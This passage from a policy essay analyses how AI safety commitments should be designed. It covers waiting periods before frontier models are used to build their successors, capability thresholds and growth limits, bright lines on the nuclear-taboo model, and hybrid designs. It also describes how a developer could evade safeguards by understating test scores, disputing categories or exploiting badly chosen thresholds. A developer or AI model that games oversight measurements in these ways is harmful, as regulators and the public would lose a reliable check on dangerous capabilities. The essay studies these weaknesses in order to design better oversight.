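Deadlines for the government are riskier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to a proposed federal framework partly because developers could release a model if official testing ran late. Under such a rule, an underfunded agency would approve dangerous models by missing its deadline. If release instead required explicit approval, a slow agency could block harmless models. Which rule is worse depends on how dangerous the models are, which can't be determined from a date.

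Drafters can restore some of the link to risk by scheduling reviews. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether the state should change its definitions of frontier models and developers. If capability advances quickly, the definitions can be out of date for about a year before the department recommends a change, and they stay out of date until the legislature acts. Parties to a private contract can review it faster, but a party that benefits from the old terms can take part in every review and still refuse to change them.

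What happens to a term if the parties do nothing matters a great deal, because it determines who has to negotiate. If the term expires automatically, the party that wants to keep it has to negotiate, whereas if it only comes up for review, the party that wants to change it does. Suppose a developer has agreed to strict security rules that it now finds expensive. It can wait for the rules to lapse if they have an expiry date, but it has to persuade someone to relax them if they only come up for review. An expiry date is therefore a poor choice for a safeguard that may become more important as AI improves, but a reasonable one for a privilege such as an exclusive licence.

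### A wait before models help to build their successors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress in September 2026. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. The legislation would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models.

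Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement is a spectrum, though people often treat it as something that either happens or doesn't. At one end, AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations. At the other, a model might build its successor without any human involvement or understanding, which Amodei considers too dangerous for any company to attempt. A rule has to draw a line somewhere between the two. The proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much stronger model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could make the wait substantially longer.

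The next model doesn't arrive 60 days later just because of a 60-day wait, since researchers keep working with the old model in the meantime. Suppose the new model would let them work 25 percent faster. In 60 days at the old speed they do what would have taken 48 days at the new one, so they lose 12 days:

delay = wait × (1 − 1/speed-up)

| Effect of the new model on research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
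|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent faster | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

This is an attractive feature of the proposal. The wait costs little when models barely help with research, and more as they become powerful, without anyone having to revise the rule. But the delay can never exceed the wait itself for each model, so the rule slows progress much less than its length suggests. (The formula also assumes that the next model takes longer to build than the wait lasts.)

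A more detailed model gives a similar impression. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports a wait but wants a longer one.

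Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

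Lifland calculates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. He calculates that a 14-day wait for every model would push back the two milestones by about two and four weeks. Both men can be right, because six weeks may be a large sacrifice for a company in a race and still make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

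Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, is much less impressed by the 14-day offer. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he says the offer amounts to slowing down to 85. Even if six more generations of models separate today's AI from a dangerous level, as he optimistically supposes, six waits add up to only 84 days. His arithmetic is right, but a company acting alone can't give the world much more time anyway. The experiment is more valuable as practice, because it should show whether a company can keep its own researchers from using its best model.

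Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. If he is right, a wait measured in days would be too short. A few months at the right moment could still help a great deal if Amodei is right that careful companies can make the risks very small.

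### What counts as much stronger

The waiting period would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", but Amodei's essay doesn't specify how to measure them. Suppose a regulator set the threshold at a gain of 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company could then improve its research model by 4 points four times, gaining 16 points without ever having to wait. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the strongest one that has already completed the waiting period, so that small gains add up. Even then, scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way, so a measured gain of 5 might really be 2 or 8.

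Anthropic's own version refers to a model that "advances the frontier", which is a different test. If Anthropic trained a model that was much better than its previous one but slightly behind OpenAI's, it could argue that it hadn't advanced the frontier. It also isn't obvious when training ends, since companies save copies of a model throughout the process and could use a late copy in research before the official wait began. The wait covers only work on capabilities, but a tool for finding errors in a model's reasoning could serve both safety and capability research.

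The alternatives also contain capability thresholds. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI "above a specified capability level" is developed, so someone has to specify that level.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, because its discussion draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are sponsoring the bill in the House of Representatives. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), says the bill would set minimum standards that states can exceed, impose civil penalties for violations, and create emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

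A growth limit is harder to enforce than a threshold, because the regulator has to compare two models' scores, and both contain error. Suppose the limit is 10 points a year and the score of a company's best model rises from 160 to 171 in a year. If each score is uncertain by 3 points and the errors are independent, the real gain is probably between 7 and 15 points, so the regulator can't tell whether the company stayed well within the limit or exceeded it by as much as half.

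The regulator also has to decide whether to limit the growth of each company or of the frontier as a whole. A limit on each company would protect the leader by stopping companies that had fallen behind from catching up. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, was a large jump for Anthropic but seems to have been close to the industry trend. A limit on the whole frontier would let companies that were behind improve freely until they caught up with the leader, but two companies near the front could then each claim that the other had used up the year's allowance.

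The Institute for Security and Technology similarly objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement or loss of control. The federal framework it examined would leave a government centre to develop them later, together with the companies the centre was supposed to measure. Precise wording in the law wouldn't solve this problem. The Institute notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of an incident companies had to report.

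Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A regulator could check such a cap against chip purchases and data centre records, without ranking models. The cap would still be only loosely connected to the pace of progress. If research labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in the formula that Ajeya Cotra used to analyse Anthropic's acceleration, a company cut to a quarter of its experiment compute would improve its methods half as fast. But if AI then made its researchers four times as productive, the company would return to its original pace without exceeding the cap, and the regulator would have to lower the cap again to keep progress slow.

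## Single thresholds and graduated designs compared

Caps, brackets and waiting periods require someone to keep measuring and adjusting. A single clear threshold needs much less upkeep, and the best evidence that one can work comes from the history of nuclear weapons.

### The case for a bright line

No nuclear war broke out in the 1960s, although the novelist C. P. Snow had called one within the decade a "mathematical certainty" in 1960 unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. The economist Thomas Schelling (2005), in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, gives much of the credit to a taboo that covers every nuclear weapon, whatever its size.

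By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, and some military planners thought the nuclear taboo shouldn't apply to these small weapons. A graduated rule based on explosive power would probably have allowed them. Opponents argued that there would be no natural place to stop after the first small bomb, and sometimes compared using one to "one little drink" for a recovering alcoholic. In the 1970s, American arms-control experts dismissed even a plan to make clean electricity by exploding tiny nuclear bombs underground. As far as Schelling could tell, they thought that even "good" nuclear explosions should stay unacceptable.

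"No nuclear weapons" is a focal point, an option that people settle on because it stands out, even if they can't negotiate. Indiana University traces the idea to Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. National borders are focal points too. During the Korean War, the United States never bombed airbases in China, and Chinese aircraft from Manchuria touched their wheels down in North Korea on the way to their targets so their raids would count as starting there.

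AGI has some of this appeal because it is a single idea that most people have heard of. Journalists would notice if a company broke a promise about it, and a campaign could form around "no AGI without public consent" much more easily than around a schedule of index scores.

A bright line also resists gradual erosion. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that scores above 160 on some index, then makes an exception for a useful model that scores 162. Ten exceptions of this size would raise the limit to 180, though none of them would look like a serious breach. Each exception can also make the next one easier, which Volokh (2003) calls a cost-lowering slippery slope in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*.

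Anthropic's promise to pause weakened in a similar way. According to GovAI, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version let it do so if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and the third dropped the promise. Defenders of bright lines can reasonably argue that the weakening began with the exceptions.

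Experiments also show that a clear threshold helps people cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put students in groups of ten and let each buy chips for the group. If a group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost money. Members could first make non-binding pledges. When they knew the threshold was 150, 18 of 20 groups reached it, and about half of the students bought exactly 15 chips, their equal share. Knowing how much they would lose by falling short made no significant difference.

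### Promises that are cheap to make

A company can benefit from a promise about AGI as soon as it makes it, but has to give something up only when the promise falls due. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem, called time inconsistency, in 1977. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) gives the example of a government that promises low inflation so that workers accept small pay rises. Once they have, it can reduce unemployment for a while by letting inflation rise. Even a well-meaning government may break its promise, because the best policy changes once people have responded. If people expect this, they won't believe the promise.

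Anthropic got much of the benefit of its 2023 policy early. It wanted to start a "race to the top", and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. By 2026 those frameworks were in place, and a pause would have put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive describing competitors as "blazing ahead". Anthropic could have reached different conclusions in 2023 and 2026 with the same aims.

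A visible threshold helps with this problem because breaking a clear promise is embarrassing. But a large, sudden consequence makes it more tempting to deny that AI has reached the threshold. GovAI reports that Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a higher threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause.

Kydland and Prescott considered long-run rules that are difficult to change. Such rules make promises more credible but leave policymakers less able to respond to surprises. Later reforms in New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and elsewhere mostly gave monetary policy decisions to independent central bankers with a stated objective instead. A commitment about AI could similarly fix its purpose and let an independent body decide how to apply it.

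### A line that nobody can find

Most of the benefits of a sharp threshold disappear if people don't know where it is. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Groups proposed buying more chips than groups that knew the threshold, about 166 on average, but bought fewer than 80. Most students bought fewer than they had pledged. Sixteen of 20 groups were certain to miss the threshold, and the other four had at least an 80 percent chance of missing it.

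Even a little uncertainty about a threshold can undermine cooperation. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg) describes a later experiment in which no group succeeded when the threshold range was 140 to 160, and 40 percent did when it was 145 to 155. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered most when players didn't know the odds of each possible threshold. AGI is closer to this case, because experts disagree about how to define it and how likely each definition is to matter.

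An uncertain threshold can still be useful. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, note that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. These games are also a better guide to a danger that rivals share than to a licence dispute, in which one company gains what the other loses.

Another weakness of the nuclear comparison is that AGI is a degree of ability, while Schelling's lines mostly separate kinds of act, such as using a nuclear weapon or crossing a border, which observers can usually recognize. A promise not to build AGI is more like a promise not to build a "very powerful" bomb, which would have let the planners with small nuclear weapons argue that the promise didn't cover them.

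A distant trigger can also encourage people to postpone preparation. Anthropic left the safeguards for its later safety levels largely undefined, hoping to work them out as its models improved. By 2026 it had concluded that some of these safeguards might be impossible without help from other companies or governments. It cited the think tank RAND, which says security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

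Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested what happens when people learn late that they need to do more. Groups of five had ten rounds to contribute tokens and expected to need about 100. Halfway through, some groups learned they would need about 150. These groups gave much more after the warning, but only 28 to 36 percent of them reached 150, compared with 64 percent of groups that had known the target from the start. A group could give at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so any group that had given fewer than 50 by the halfway point could no longer reach 150.

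### Three designs on three paths

In a hypothetical example, a developer's AI scores 150 on an index of general capability and 150 on a separate index of hacking ability. The AI becomes seriously dangerous when its hacking score reaches 170. The developer should have safeguards in place by then, and these cost $10 million a month. Any score could be wrong by 5 points.

Under a single AGI threshold, all the safeguards become due when an expert panel finds that AI has reached AGI. As in the earlier example of a disputed period, people can disagree about whether AI has reached AGI while the general score is between 155 and 185, but here the developer is the one who denies it. The panel sets the AGI threshold at a score of 170, which happens to match the danger point. The panel takes three months to decide a hard case and one month to decide an easy one.

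Under separate thresholds, the developer tests hacking and four other abilities before every release. Safeguards against hacking become due at a hacking score of 160, which leaves a safety margin of 10 points. Under a sliding schedule, the share of safeguards required depends on the general score. It is zero at a score of 150 and rises by 5 percentage points for each additional point, reaching 100 percent at 170. The developer recalculates the share every quarter.

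| Design | Both scores rise 15 points a year | Both scores jump 40 points in one release | Hacking rises 40 points a year, general ability 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AGI threshold | 3 months late, 15-month dispute | 1 month late, no dispute over the score | 3 years 9 months late, dispute of 3 years 3 months |
| Separate thresholds | 8 months early, 8-month dispute | Due at once, no dispute | 3 months early, 3-month dispute |
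| Sliding schedule | 94 percent due on time, the rest 2 months late, small disputes each quarter | Up to 3 months late, no dispute | 13 percent due on time, all due 3½ years late |

With steady growth, the AI becomes dangerous after 16 months. Critics can claim AGI from the fourth month, but the panel doesn't settle the matter until the nineteenth. The separate hacking threshold takes effect in the eighth month, or the twelfth if the test score is 5 points too low. The sliding schedule has no single disputed period, but a 5-point error changes the required safeguards by up to a quarter, so the parties can have a smaller dispute at every review.

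The developer gains by understating its scores. If it underreports them by 5 points without being caught, it delays the safeguards by four months under either threshold design and saves $40 million. It saves almost the same amount under the sliding schedule, so a graduated design doesn't necessarily reduce the total reward for cheating. But the developer then has to give a false score at six reviews instead of influencing one decision, so others have more chances to catch it. If a finding of AGI would also end large payments to an investor, the developer might instead gain by overstating its scores.

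The single threshold does much better after a jump. A score of 190 is so high that a 5-point error doesn't matter, and the panel can decide quickly. The sliding schedule does worst, because a release just after a quarterly review could leave the AI without any of the safeguards for three months. Separate thresholds work immediately if the developer tests before release, but the developer gets no warning from the safety margin. If the safeguards take six months to build, the developer has to hold back a very valuable model for that long, and will be tempted to find a reason to release it early.

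When hacking ability grows much faster than general ability, the AI becomes dangerous after six months, while its general score has barely changed. For years, the panel can correctly find that it isn't AGI. If general ability stalled at 165, the AI would never reach the single threshold, despite being dangerous. The developer could avoid its duties by pointing to the general score, without falsifying anything.

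Separate thresholds do best in the table only because the drafters included one for hacking. If they had left out the ability that advanced fastest, the safeguards would never become due, and even a panel that acted almost four years late would do better. Separate thresholds are also expensive to apply. If each test of one ability costs $1 million and the developer releases four models a year, testing five abilities costs $20 million a year. Scoring an index every quarter, at $1 million per score, costs $4 million a year. A panel might cost $5 million per inquiry, which is cheap if it meets once but less so if critics ask for a ruling every few months.

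No design is best for every path AI capability could take. Since 2023, overall growth has looked mostly steady, with faster progress in some fields, but a commitment that could last a decade should also allow for a large jump.

### A mixed design

A commitment could combine the strengths of all three designs. Most of its duties would be graduated, with security, monitoring and outside testing increasing as AI ability grows in each dangerous field. The parties would review these requirements every quarter and before any unusually large release. Anthropic has proposed a similar "regulatory ladder" for governments, with policies that scale with increasing risk.

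The commitment would also have a few hard limits on acts that nobody can undo, where Schelling's argument is strongest. A company can't recall copies of a model's weights once it has published them, so the rule could bar it from publishing any model's weights until an independent decider has cleared that model. The decider would still need to judge how dangerous the model is, but everyone could see whether the company had waited for permission. The same approach suits a promise to hand over research to a competitor, since the competitor can't forget what it has learned.

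The body that decides whether a threshold has been met should have members with fixed terms, its own funding and access to unreleased models. Fixed terms would prevent what happened at OpenAI, where most of the people entitled to declare AGI were replaced during a crisis. Finding qualified people may be hard. GovAI says that Anthropic considers broad outside review infeasible for now because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI suggests that a company could encourage such organisations to form by committing to work with them.

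Each graduated duty also needs an early-warning margin, so that safeguards are ready before the danger arrives. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy allowed release under its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. A drafter can make this more precise:

margin = speed of growth × time needed to build the safeguards + measurement error

If ability grows by 15 points a year, the safeguards take six months to build, and scores could be wrong by 5 points, the margin should be 12.5 points, so the 10-point margin in the example was slightly too small. If hacking ability grows by 40 points a year, the margin should be 25 points, and work should have started at a score of 145, before the example begins. The decider should recalculate the margin when growth speeds up.

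Early warnings also have to be precise. Hurlstone and colleagues found in 2025 that a warning halfway through their game increased cooperation when it narrowed the threshold to within 10 percent, but not to within 30 percent. No practical margin can cover a 40-point jump, so the developer also needs to test each model before release and delay the release if the safeguards aren't ready.

The parties should agree in advance what happens if the decider can't reach a decision. A panel of five can split two against two if one member withdraws over a conflict of interest. If the existing terms continue during a deadlock, whoever benefits from them has a reason to cause one. The company should have to wait for a decision before doing anything irreversible. It could pay disputed sums into escrow until the decider rules. For ordinary safeguards, the stricter level could apply for up to three months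 while an alternate member breaks the tie.

Finally, the parties should revise the terms on a schedule, perhaps once a year, and after major surprises. In the 2026 experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, the pledges players made halfway through predicted how much their group gave, but their initial pledges didn't. To guard against pressure to relax duties just before they apply, the commitment could let the parties tighten a duty immediately but require the decider's consent and a year's notice to loosen one. A company would then have to ask for relief before it knew exactly how much the duty would cost.

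The annual review should also look for dangers that the drafters left out. If a general capability index rises sharply, the decider could order a broad search for new dangerous abilities, even if no listed test has reached its threshold. General capability would still be a trigger, but for an investigation rather than a complete change of terms.

### Does complexity make evasion easier?

One objection to the mixed design is that a company can evade a complicated commitment more easily than a simple one. If the design covers five fields, each with its own test, scale and margin, the company could dispute 15 things. It might classify a worrying result as programming ability instead of hacking, or shrink a margin by claiming that its safeguards take two months to build instead of six.

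Bank regulators have debated for years whether simple or complex rules work better. In a 2012 paper, "The Dog and the Frisbee", Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England argued that complex rules can lead people to "manage to the rules". The title refers to how a dog can catch a Frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays constant, without calculating the Frisbee's path. According to Mondo Visione, a financial news service, Haldane found that simple measures, such as a bank's capital as a share of its total assets, predicted crises better than measures that weighted each asset by risk.

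Suppose a bank has $100 billion in loans and must hold capital worth 8 percent of their risk-weighted value. At full weight it needs $8 billion. If it persuades its regulator that the loans deserve half weight, it needs only $4 billion for the same loans. A simple rule of 5 percent of all assets requires $5 billion either way. Kwak (2012) summarises the argument that such rules are easier to monitor and harder to game.

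Noss and Murphy (2017), in *The Dog and the Boomerang*, reply that some financial risks are like a boomerang, whose path a simple rule can't follow. A limit on total assets counts a safe government bond the same as a risky loan, which gives a bank a reason to choose the loan. A single AGI threshold has a similar fault because it treats all models below it the same, even one with dangerous hacking abilities.

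Banking rules now use both kinds of measure, with the simple one as a minimum. The hard limits can serve as the minimum in an AI commitment. A company might argue successfully for a lower level of monitoring, but it still couldn't publish the weights without permission. Drafters can also reduce the complexity by using one scale for several fields and having the decider set the margins.

Patrick Honohan, then governor of Ireland's central bank, suggested in the Kansas City Fed's published discussion of Haldane's paper that complex rules are a problem partly because they are formal. A regulator that uses discretion also follows very complex rules, but banks can't game them because the regulator never writes them down. An AI decider could similarly keep some test questions secret and change them for each model. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the decider, but the decider could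 publish questions once it stopped using them.

All these answers depend on an independent decider. If a developer writes the scales, runs the tests and judges the results, the objection is probably right, and the mixed design would give the developer many more ways to excuse itself than a short promise. Until a credible decider exists, a few hard limits and some duties with fixed start dates would be safer than an elaborate schedule that the developer administers.
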